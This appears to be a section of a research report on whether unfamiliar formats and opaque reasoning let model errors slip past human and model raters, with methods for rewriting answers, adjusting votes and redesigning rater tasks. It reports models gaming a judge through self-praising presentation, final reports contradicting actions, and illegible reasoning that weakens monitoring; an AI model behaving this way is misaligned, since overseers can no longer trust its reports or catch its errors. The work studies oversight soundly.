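In that experiment, people judged the same text that the model used to work out its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning separately before they answer, and raters usually see only the answer. Either the reasoning or the answer can therefore become illegible while the other stays clear.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models. The models had answered competition mathematics problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from a law school entrance test. The researchers gave the beginning of each text to one of two small models, which had to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings and averaged the small model's accuracy over all of them. A high average means the text helps a weaker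 model reach the right answer, and a low one may mean it skips steps the weaker model needs.

More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, and adjusting for length hardly changed this. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. But Roytburg and colleagues describe the correlation as weak, and there were exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 shared third place for accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness.

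The evidence looks weaker still if we compare the models' overall rankings. A rough calculation from the published ranks gives a correlation of about −0.17, which is easily compatible with no relationship when there are only 12 models. The models also differ in size, developer and training, so the comparison can't show that training for accuracy made their reasoning less helpful.

The measure also provides little direct evidence about missed errors. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly, so the small models were completing sound reasoning rather than looking for mistakes. But they found some evidence that the measure predicts how well weak models can check reasoning in mathematics and logic, though less so when the reasoning relies on facts.

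A text that helps a small model may also not help a person in a hurry. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B all ranked in the top four for helpfulness, but their reasoning texts often repeated themselves and averaged about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens, too long for anyone to read carefully in 45 seconds. In the prover-verifier game, making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check, but those solutions were short enough for people to read.

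Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released to selected partners in June 2026, provides more direct evidence of hard-to-follow reasoning. It describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and, on rare occasions, almost completely illegible passages. In an automated audit of about 2,900 test sessions per model, Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible reasoning than the three earlier Claude models tested. A model judge gave those scores, so they are only indirect evidence of how difficult people would find the text.

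In one example, a Chinese word for "prove" appears in the middle of an English sentence, but the rest is fairly easy to follow. The most extreme example comes from training on a card puzzle, where the model began in ordinary language but gradually changed to a mixture of card symbols, arrows, invented abbreviations and skull emojis, with hyphens between the words. Anthropic found this in most of the puzzle episodes with long reasoning.

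The shorthand may have helped the model keep track of the cards, like private notes that only their writer understands. It seems unlikely that the model developed it to mislead a rater. Anthropic reports that in such episodes the model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person. The notation therefore mostly stayed out of the text a rater would see.

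The trend has not continued in one direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that illegible reasoning was slightly more common than in Claude Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was also better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this control as weak evidence that the model's reasoning may be harder to monitor, even if the words are easier to read.

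### The text that people see

Some people who tried Mythos 5 before its release complained about its visible writing. According to Anthropic, the main themes of their feedback included "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and less explanation of what the model was doing. These were informal comments, and Anthropic says none of them were entirely new compared with earlier models. It's unclear from them whether people missed more errors, or whether the dense writing had spread from the reasoning text.

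A related measure for later models concerns honesty rather than clarity. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, an automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes and 0.59% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so it would probably miss a report that was accurate but too dense for a reader to notice the problem.

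Anthropic also found evidence that training affected how a model presented its work. Some of the coding tasks used to train Mythos 5 based rewards on a model judge's view of its behaviour. Using a different version of the model, Anthropic compared internal activity on a plain sentence about writing code with activity on sentences that also mentioned a grader, and identified patterns associated with being graded. The researchers then suppressed these patterns while the model worked on coding tasks where it was most likely to exploit the judge.

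In the text written for users, the model less often described minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct or declared that it had followed the instructions. Its reward on those tasks also fell. The researchers didn't measure other effects precisely, but they found that the change mainly affected presentation rather than the content of the solutions or the approach to the problem.

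This is fairly strong evidence that a model judge's scores can encourage a style of presentation, and that the style depends partly on the model representing that something will grade it. Drift alone wouldn't explain that dependence. But Anthropic didn't test whether the habits helped wrong answers gain approval. These habits are also familiar ways of making work look careful, like the long lists of references that impressed the assessors in Oliveira and colleagues' study. A statement that the model followed every instruction might lead a busy rater to check less, but it might also be true.

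The habits may be less common when people use the model for real work. Internal signs of grader awareness were much rarer in Anthropic employees' ordinary coding sessions than in training. When the researchers edited training tasks to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training tasks must also encourage this style. Developers should test the model on realistic requests as well as on its training tasks to see what both users and raters will read.

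## Rewriting answers in a standard format before review

Developers can also leave the model's training alone and use format normalization, which means rewriting every answer in one standard format before raters see it. If raters always saw the average-speed problem worked out in ordinary sentences and arithmetic, a model would gain nothing by answering in prefix notation. But a light rewrite leaves most of the unfamiliarity in place, and a heavy one may change what the answer claims, including its errors.

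### From removing bold type to paraphrasing

The methods in this table run from the most mechanical to the most interpretive.

| Method | What it preserves by construction | What may stay unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Removing markup such as bold type and headings | The words and their order | Notation, structure, framing |
| Code formatter | What the program does | Loops and branches, names, the split into functions |
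| Notation converter with fixed rules | The calculation | The order of the argument, and any notation the rules don't cover |
| Fixed template that a model fills in | Only the template's headings | The wording under each heading |
| Paraphrase by a model | Nothing | Possibly very little |

A short program can turn `/ + 30 60 2` into (30 + 60)/2, because prefix notation has fixed rules. If it also replaces `M p q` with its definition, the rater sees (30 + 60)/2 = 45, which many people will recognise as a simple average. The answer is still wrong, because the program has no rules about speeds and cannot correct it.

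Rewriting answers in a standard format doesn't work for notation a model has made up. The faulty proof about x² = xy defined R(u) in an English sentence, so a converter has to interpret that sentence before it can write u/x. A converter that can do this may also detect that x can't be zero and add the condition the proof left out.

Code raises the same problem. A formatter can't turn the countdown loop from the price example into an ordinary `for` loop, because that requires working out which prices the loop visits. A faithful conversion would begin `for i in range(1, len(prices))`, which keeps the bug and makes it much easier to see. But a model trained on many ordinary loops might write the more common `for i in range(len(prices))`, which would fix the bug and hide it from the rater.

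### A translator that keeps the answer

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used grade-school mathematics to try the two-model approach that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, solely for correct answers and then froze it. A translator built from the same base model received each problem with the solver's working and rewrote the working in a form meant to be easy to check.

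The translator trained for eight rounds in a version of the prover-verifier game that kept the sneaky role but replaced the helpful role with a faithful one. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
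| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. High agreement was expected, because the translator's prompt included the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. Splitting the work in two therefore protects accuracy almost by design. Kim and Lee ran no human study, so they did not test whether the rewritten solutions are easier for people to check.

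The 22.3% is also a poor guide to how much the original game reduces performance, because Kim and Lee changed several details of the method, used a much weaker model than Kirchner and colleagues did, and stopped training in the fourth round. They also suggest that the prover may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its solution.

A matching final answer doesn't show that the translator preserved the reasoning. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver had to find the total. The solver worked out 42 × 3 = 126, added 42 and got 168. In the last round, the faithful translator wrote the 42 and the 126, left out the addition, and gave the answer as 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. Although 168 is correct, a reader who looked only at the steps might well find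 126 more convincing.

The reward also gave the translator no clear reason to make the solver's wrong answers look wrong. When the solver was wrong, a faithful translation lost reward if it convinced the verifier more than average, but lost even more if it convinced the verifier less than average.

### When the rewriter repairs the error

The most serious danger is that a rewriter corrects an error and the rater rightly approves the corrected version. The approval then rewards the model for its original, wrong answer, which affects training in the same way as an error the rater missed.

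Let q be the share of wrong answers that the rewriter repairs, and m the missed-error rate for those it leaves wrong. If raters accept every repaired answer, the overall missed-error rate is

q + (1 − q)·m

In the invented example used throughout, a perfect rewriter would cut the rate from 50% to 30%. If the rewriter repaired 10% of wrong answers, the rate would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, so about a third of the benefit would be lost. If it repaired about 29% of them (q = 0.2/0.7), all of the benefit would be lost.

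The formula assumes that the rewriter repairs a typical selection of errors. If it repaired only errors that raters would have caught, the rate at q = 0.1 would be 40%, and the benefit would disappear at q = 0.2. If it repaired only errors that raters would have missed, the rate would stay at 30%. Small slips are probably the easiest to repair, but they could fall into either group.

Training could also increase q. A wrong answer that the rewriter always repairs gets as much approval as a right one, so training does not discourage that error. Training may even shift the model toward such errors and away from ones that survive the rewrite. No experiment here has tested this.

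In practice, q seems to depend on how much the rewriter has to interpret. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, asked ten openly available models to transcribe images of false equations made up of real handwritten digits, such as 37 × 9 = 533. The models wrote the true equation (37 × 9 = 333) in between 1.0% and 10.4% of readings. In a second set of equations they did this 431 times, when ordinary misreading would explain only about 42. Newer commercial models did it too, at rates of 3.4% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. On photographs of handwritten solutions, the ten open models replaced a wrong value with the correct one in 7% to 32% of readings.

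When the same ten models only had to copy false equations from typed text, none corrected more than 0.7% of them. Evidently, models can copy an error unchanged when they have nothing to interpret.

Telling a model not to correct anything makes repairs rarer but doesn't always prevent them. The instruction lowered the repair rate of all ten models, from a range of 0.9–8.0% to 0.0–6.2%. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also tried showing the models one symbol at a time, so that they couldn't use the rest of the equation. Repairs became rarer, but the models became much worse at transcribing true equations. A rewriter that sees only one step of an answer at a time might likewise make fewer repairs but misunderstand more.

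Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience with calculus quizzes in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*. Their transcription model occasionally corrected students' mistakes, and it still did so in just under 2% of samples after they told it not to. This figure is a share of all samples, whereas q is a share of wrong answers. If one in five quiz answers contained a mistake, repairs in 2% of all answers would mean the model had repaired 10% of the wrong ones.

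Conversion into a formal language needs far more interpretation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks them, and shows each student in ordinary mathematical language how it interpreted each step. The system translated 18% of incorrect steps unfaithfully, compared with 2% of correct ones. If all the unfaithful translations of incorrect steps repaired the errors, and the other rates were as in the invented example, raters would miss about 43% of errors and rewriting would lose most of its benefit.

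In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured such repairs on a larger scale. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model alter each one to make it wrong. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean statements, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each statement. The researchers counted a "silent correction" when a wrong step became a provable statement.

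The four systems trained specially for this kind of translation made many silent corrections. The one that best preserved correct steps made the most on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made considerably fewer. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is probably a side effect of training systems to produce correct Lean. If so, a developer who trained a rewriter to produce solutions that a checker accepts would be teaching it to repair errors. Kim and Lee require the final answer to stay the same, which rules out some repairs, but a rewriter could still fix a faulty step that led to a right answer.

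Translation can also make an error disappear without correcting it. In one example from Cornish and colleagues, the translation changed x from a real number to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the starting assumption, 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

Showing people the original next to the rewrite lets them catch some of these changes. In 11 rounds of revision in Guo and colleagues' study, students discovered a mistake because the system's version of a step differed from what they had written. In three other cases they missed the difference, usually because the system had marked the altered step as correct. But these students had written the proofs and knew what they meant. A rater would have to read the original to compare the two, and the rewrite was meant to spare raters from reading an unfamiliar format.

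### New errors and lost information

Rewriters can also introduce errors into correct answers. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) examines passages that a language model had rewritten with one deliberate change of meaning, such as replacing "often" with "always". A reviewer checked 24 of them and found that 20 also changed the meaning in some other way. One rewrite also turned a tentative inference in an astronomy passage into a definite claim. Many such changes would not affect a rater's verdict, but in a proof or a medical answer, changing "often" to "always" may be enough to make the answer wrong.

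Suppose a rewriter introduces errors into 5% of correct answers, and raters treat these like any other wrong answers. In the invented example, the approval rate for correct answers in the familiar format would fall from 90% to 87%. If the rewriter also corrected 10% of wrong answers, sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.46, compared with 1.81 for a perfect rewriter and 0.84 for answers left in the unfamiliar format. A moderately unreliable rewriter could therefore still be worth using.

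However, some formats contain information that the rater needs. Removing superscripts turns 10² into 102, and removing indentation can change what a Python program does or stop it running. The transcription systems that Yu and colleagues tried sometimes included work that a student had crossed out, presenting withdrawn claims as current. Lamport's numbered layout for proofs gives every step its own reason, so merging the steps into a paragraph would hide any gaps that the layout was designed to expose.

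A standard format also has to suit the people who use it. Converting Lisp to ordinary arithmetic would help most raters, but it could slow down the few who read Lisp every day. A developer with both kinds of rater could let each one choose a format, if the conversion was mechanical enough to trust.

### Tests with model judges

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of rewriting before review. A language model rewrites a proof as a set of short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary mathematical language. The same model can then compare the rewrite with the original and fix any differences. Next it checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. A final step identifies which reported problems are serious.

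Rewriting an answer in a standard format can expose an error. One AI-written solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 2 and −3. The rewritten version put the earlier result right beside the argument that misused it, and the model detected the mismatch.

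The researchers tested the method on 16 proofs of research-level problems by AI systems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors.

| What the model judged | Referees' errors found | Reported errors that matched a referee's |
|---|---|---|
| The original proof | 54% | 76% |
| The rewritten proof, module by module | 66% | 77% |

The difference is only about three errors, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But judging the original repeatedly found hardly any more errors, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. In a larger test on 200 solutions to competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts, and the rewriting method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

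Much of the benefit might come from checking small pieces one at a time, whatever their format. To test this, Barkallah and colleagues had the model judge the whole rewritten proof at once. It did worse than the full method but better than a model that judged the original proof, which is fairly good evidence that the new format itself helped. The results also got worse when they left out the comparison between the rewrite and the original, as we would expect if some rewrites were unfaithful.

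However, the original proofs were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so the experiment tests whether a more explicit format helps, and only indirectly whether a more familiar one does. It also used no human raters. People may find a proof split into modules as tedious as some of Lamport's readers found his structured proofs, and a tired rater could miss more errors.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives the prompts for a more drastic way to compare two answers, in which a model rewrites both as passages that are identical except for the answer itself. Differences in style then can't affect the verdict, but the rewriting also removes each answer's own reasoning. The method therefore suits short factual answers better than proofs or programs, where the error is often in the reasoning.

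Removing familiar formatting may not help a strong judge much. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model add professional-looking formatting to wrong answers to mathematics problems without fixing the errors, and left the right answers in plain text. Three recent model judges still picked the right answer 91% to 98% of the time, so removing the formatting could have raised their accuracy by at most 9 percentage points. Having the judges re-examine their own verdicts for bias raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points without any rewriting. Invented citations did more harm. When the wrong answer included them, one judge picked the right answer only 51% of the time. A program that removes markup would leave those citations in place.

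Soumik recommends putting answers in a standard format before judging them but didn't test whether this helps. No known study has tested whether human raters catch more errors when answers are rewritten from an unfamiliar format into a familiar one.

### Adjusting the votes instead

A developer who doesn't trust a rewriter can leave the answers alone and correct for style afterwards. The best-known method is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe in a post that LMSYS (2024) published in August 2024. The usual calculation for ranking models in Chatbot Arena gives each one a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between the two strengths. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

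probability that A beats B = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ·z)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, z is the difference in style, and γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The calculation estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes.

Li and colleagues included four features: length and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Of the four features, length mattered most.

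Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and users like the extra length. If the style term is 0.4, the wordier model wins about 60% of the votes. The usual calculation would rate that model as stronger, while style control attributes its advantage to length and ranks the two as equals. When Li and colleagues applied the method to real votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

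Others have since adopted the idea. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends it to the emotional tone of answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for length, markdown and loading time. *WorldPM* (2025) uses a similar correction when testing models that predict human preferences.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that style control can't fully separate style from quality, because it relies on existing user votes rather than an experiment. If longer answers are often better because they explain more, style control will remove some of the credit they deserve.

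Style control can't help raters find errors, because it is applied only after they vote. If a user votes for a wrong answer because its notation hides the mistake, the vote still counts for that answer. The adjustment changes how much evidence the votes provide about each model on average, but it doesn't identify the mistaken votes.

The style adjustment may not even detect that a format hides errors. In the invented example, raters accept 70% of answers in both formats when two-thirds of the answers are right. A style term based on overall approval would then be zero, and the adjustment would change nothing, although raters miss more errors in the unfamiliar format. Detecting this would require a separate style term for wrong answers, and someone would first have to establish which answers were wrong.

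## Measuring format effects and changing the rater's task

An experiment can show whether an unfamiliar format hides errors, which votes alone can't. Raters judge answers already known to be right or wrong, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar format. If the unfamiliar format does hide errors, developers can change what they ask raters to do.

### The same answers in two formats

Researchers could start with 40 short problems like the one about average speed, and write a right and a wrong answer to each. A program with fixed rules would convert every answer from ordinary arithmetic to prefix notation, leaving the errors in place. Each rater would judge only one answer per problem, because someone who had spotted an error in one notation would recognise it in the other. Half of the answers each rater saw would be in each notation, with the version of each answer chosen at random. The time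 limit, pay and supposed author would be the same throughout.

The main comparison would be between d′ in the two formats, because a change in c alone would show only that raters were more or less lenient towards prefix notation.

Suppose raters really do catch 70% of errors in the familiar format and 50% in the unfamiliar one. The number of judgements of wrong answers needed in each format is roughly

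n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With another 91 judgements of right answers in each format, the experiment could also detect the drop in d′ from 1.81 to 0.84 in the invented example. Detecting a smaller effect, such as 70% versus 60%, takes far more data, about 353 judgements of wrong answers per format.

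The formula assumes independent judgements, but a careless rater will probably miss many errors. The standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. If each rater judged 20 wrong answers in a single format and ρ were 0.1, the experiment would need 264 judgements per format instead of 91. Having every rater judge both formats reduces the number of extra judgements needed, because a careless rater is careless in both. The researchers also need many different problems, since 91 judgements of one wrong answer would show only whether the notation hides that particular error.

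To test whether unfamiliarity is the cause, half the raters could first practise checking prefix notation, with feedback, while the others spend the same time checking ordinary arithmetic. If it is, the gap between formats should shrink more in the first group. The second group is necessary because raters may improve with any practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that unaided fact-checkers' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third rounds of their experiments. Showing that practice removes the whole 20-point gap would take about 173 judgements of wrong answers in each of the four combinations of practice and format.

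### Experiments that come close

The nearest match to this design is a test of coloured highlights in *HoT* (2025). The researchers took 120 answers, half of them wrong, in which a model had highlighted the key facts, and made a copy of each without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to one version or the other and gave them two minutes per answer.

| Version | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ | c |
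|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28% | 79% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Highlighted | 45% | 84% | 1.14 | 0.45 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the published averages. Highlights mostly made students more lenient, and may also have made them slightly less discerning. Students also decided about 15 seconds faster. A model trained on these verdicts would gain from using highlights regardless of its accuracy. But highlighting is familiar to most readers, so the experiment doesn't test an unfamiliar format.

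Less common formats can also help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four formats, all built from the same steps. Students gave the right verdict on 73.5% of solutions in plain text, 82.5% in a format resembling program code, and 85.6% in a diagram of linked boxes.

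However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have been right 90% of the time. A better measure is how often students identified the faulty step, which rose from 66.1% in plain text to 85.2% with the diagram. The new formats also came with a summary of the problem, colour coding and buttons for moving through the steps, so the benefit may not come from the notation.

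Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, with 50 participants and errors planted in some of the texts. Four of the six show how much the results varied:

| Layout | Correct reasoning flagged as wrong | Planted error located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
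| A series of smaller questions | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

The layout that most people preferred was among the worst for finding errors, so asking raters which format they like is a poor way to choose one. But the model wrote a separate text for each layout, so the texts also differed in wording and level of detail. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six layouts, and solving it in one would have helped with the others. With at most 50 judgements per layout, split between correct and faulty texts, the exact percentages are very uncertain.

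### Testing a model as it trains

An experiment with prepared answers can show that a notation hides errors, but not that training would lead a model to use it. To test the effect of training, a developer could save snapshots of the model at different stages of training and have each one answer the same problems. Raters would judge some of the answers as written and others after conversion to a familiar format, in random order and without knowing which snapshot wrote them.

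Suppose raters miss 30% of the first snapshot's errors whether they read its outputs as written or after conversion. Suppose they miss 50% of the last snapshot's errors as written and 35% after conversion. The new format would then account for about 15 points of the 20-point rise in the missed-error rate. If raters instead missed 50% of the last snapshot's errors in both versions, the model would have become more misleading in some other way, such as by inventing more convincing evidence.

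The comparison should use problems that both snapshots got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to find. Someone also has to check that the conversions preserved the errors.

The developer should also record the reward model's score for both versions. If the reward model gives the version with the notation a lower score, raters' mistakes can't explain why the notation spread. No known study has run this experiment.

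### A verdict of "cannot check"

Raters who must accept or reject every answer have no good option when they can't follow an answer, and some will accept it because they see nothing wrong. A third verdict, "cannot check", would let them withhold approval without claiming to have found an error. If this verdict carried no reward, training would favor answers that raters can check.

In the invented example, where 40% of the model's answers are right, the expected reward is 0.62 in an unfamiliar format and 0.54 in a familiar one. If raters instead marked "cannot check" on half the answers they accept in the unfamiliar format, its expected reward would fall to 0.31. At these acceptance rates, the familiar format would then earn more no matter how often the model was right.

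A "cannot check" verdict has to count as a reward of zero. If the developer instead discarded those answers, and raters used the verdict equally often for answers they would have accepted and answers they would have rejected, the average reward among the remaining answers would stay at 0.62.

This rule also penalises correct answers just because their format is new to the rater. The approval rate for correct answers in the unfamiliar format would fall from 80% to 40%, so a model might abandon a notation that experts would find useful. A developer could send answers in the unfamiliar format to specialists instead. If specialists judged them as accurately as ordinary raters judge the familiar format, the approval rate for correct answers would recover to 76%. The missed-error rate would be about 33%, and the format's expected reward would be 0.50, still below 0.54.

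Raters also need a reason to choose "unsure" only when they are unsure. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) warns that workers who earn the same for "unsure" as for an answer may always choose "unsure". It suggests paying a fixed smaller amount for "unsure", such as 70 cents, and a dollar for an answer that matches the workers' combined answer. A worker who is 80% confident should then answer, while one who is 60% confident should choose "unsure". But if a notation misled most of the raters, this scheme would pay them for making the same mistake.

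Questions with known answers avoid that problem. In *Double or Nothing* (2014), each correct answer to such a question doubles the worker's pay, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With doubling, "I'm not sure" is the better choice only for a worker who is less than 50% confident, but a rater choosing between "accept" and "reject" is always at least 50% confident in one of them. Multiplying the pay by 4/3 instead would make "cannot check" the better choice below 75% confidence.

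The studies by Lim and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues both let participants say that they couldn't judge an item, but neither trained a model on the verdicts, so the effect on training is only a prediction.

### AI critics

Another model could read the answer before the rater does and point out possible errors. For the average-speed problem, it might explain in plain English that `M` is a simple average, which is the clue the rater was missing.

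*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early system of this kind. OpenAI's contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train a model to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did by itself.

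The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided it deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the critic also selected which answers people reviewed. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the improved ratings produced a better model.

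Current critics still raise false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed short programs. Measured against a corrected answer key, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. If 10 of every 100 programs had bugs, the fuller reviews would reject about 15, roughly 5 of them wrongly. If only 1 in 100 had a bug, they would reject nearly six correct programs for every buggy one they caught. Raters therefore have to check the critic's objections as well as the answer.

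People often fail to catch a model's errors when they read its explanations. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate than chance when the explanations were wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on which a model was unsure. Showing them the model's two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people gained mostly by adopting its correct answers rather than by catching its errors.

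AI help can make raters more or less accurate, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI help for people checking the facts in a model's answers. On the items where the AI was least confident, showing only search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered raters' accuracy.

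Other results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes, and gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost by trusting its incorrect advice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates between models raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But showing fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments made no significant difference in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

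None of these studies compared familiar and unfamiliar formats. A critic that handles prefix notation well might help most where raters struggle, but raters would also be least able to notice the critic's mistakes there. The paired experiment could test this by giving half the raters a critic.

### Making checks cheaper

People may accept a wrong answer because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with 731 people who had to choose the correct exit from a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and the researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

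Some people saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw its route, either as a line drawn through the maze or as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. In the hardest mazes, the line reduced overreliance, but the list did no better than no explanation. In easy mazes, the line made no difference, presumably because people could already solve them easily.

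Both explanations gave the same route, so they were informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, but only the line made the error easy to see. This is good evidence that notation can affect how many errors people miss by changing how much effort checking takes, although the researchers recruited the group with written directions later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random. Mazes also suit pictures unusually well. Colouring the route differently after it crossed a wall eliminated overreliance, but only 15 people saw that version, and the researchers had to know where the error was to colour the route.

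Help that adds material to read can make checking take longer. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The increase disappeared when Meta hid the fixes unless reviewers chose to open them.

### Time, expertise and pay

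Researchers have tested some simpler changes to the rater's job, though none of them on answers in an unfamiliar format.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| More time | No controlled test here; contractors who took about 50 minutes still missed bugs that CriticGPT caught |
| Specialist raters | Mathematicians caught clear errors in proofs that students often missed, but all read the same format |
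| Planted errors | Tested for monitoring raters, but not for reducing missed errors |
| Higher pay for correct answers | Reduced overreliance in the maze task |
| Pay for each error found | Only proposed |

More time should help raters who can follow the notation, but only slowly. It should not help those who lack the knowledge to recognise the error. Giving some raters two minutes and others ten in the paired experiment could separate these cases. Specialists cost more, so a developer might reserve them for answers that ordinary raters can't check.

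In the maze task, 114 people each earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when the bonus was larger. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time, so checking its suggestion was worth at most about 12 cents with the larger bonus and a quarter of a cent with the smaller one. But a larger bonus can't help raters find errors they lack the ability to detect. Wen and colleagues also paid raters more for correct verdicts, and those raters still missed more errors after the model was trained.

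Paying only for errors found would encourage raters to reject everything. A fine for false alarms prevents this, but its size affects how readily they reject answers. With a 50-cent bonus for each error caught and a 10-cent fine for each correct answer rejected, it pays to reject any answer that seems more than one-sixth likely to be wrong. If the bonus and fine were equal, that threshold would be one-half. Either scheme might also make raters check more carefully, which would raise d′, but the paired experiment would have to show that.

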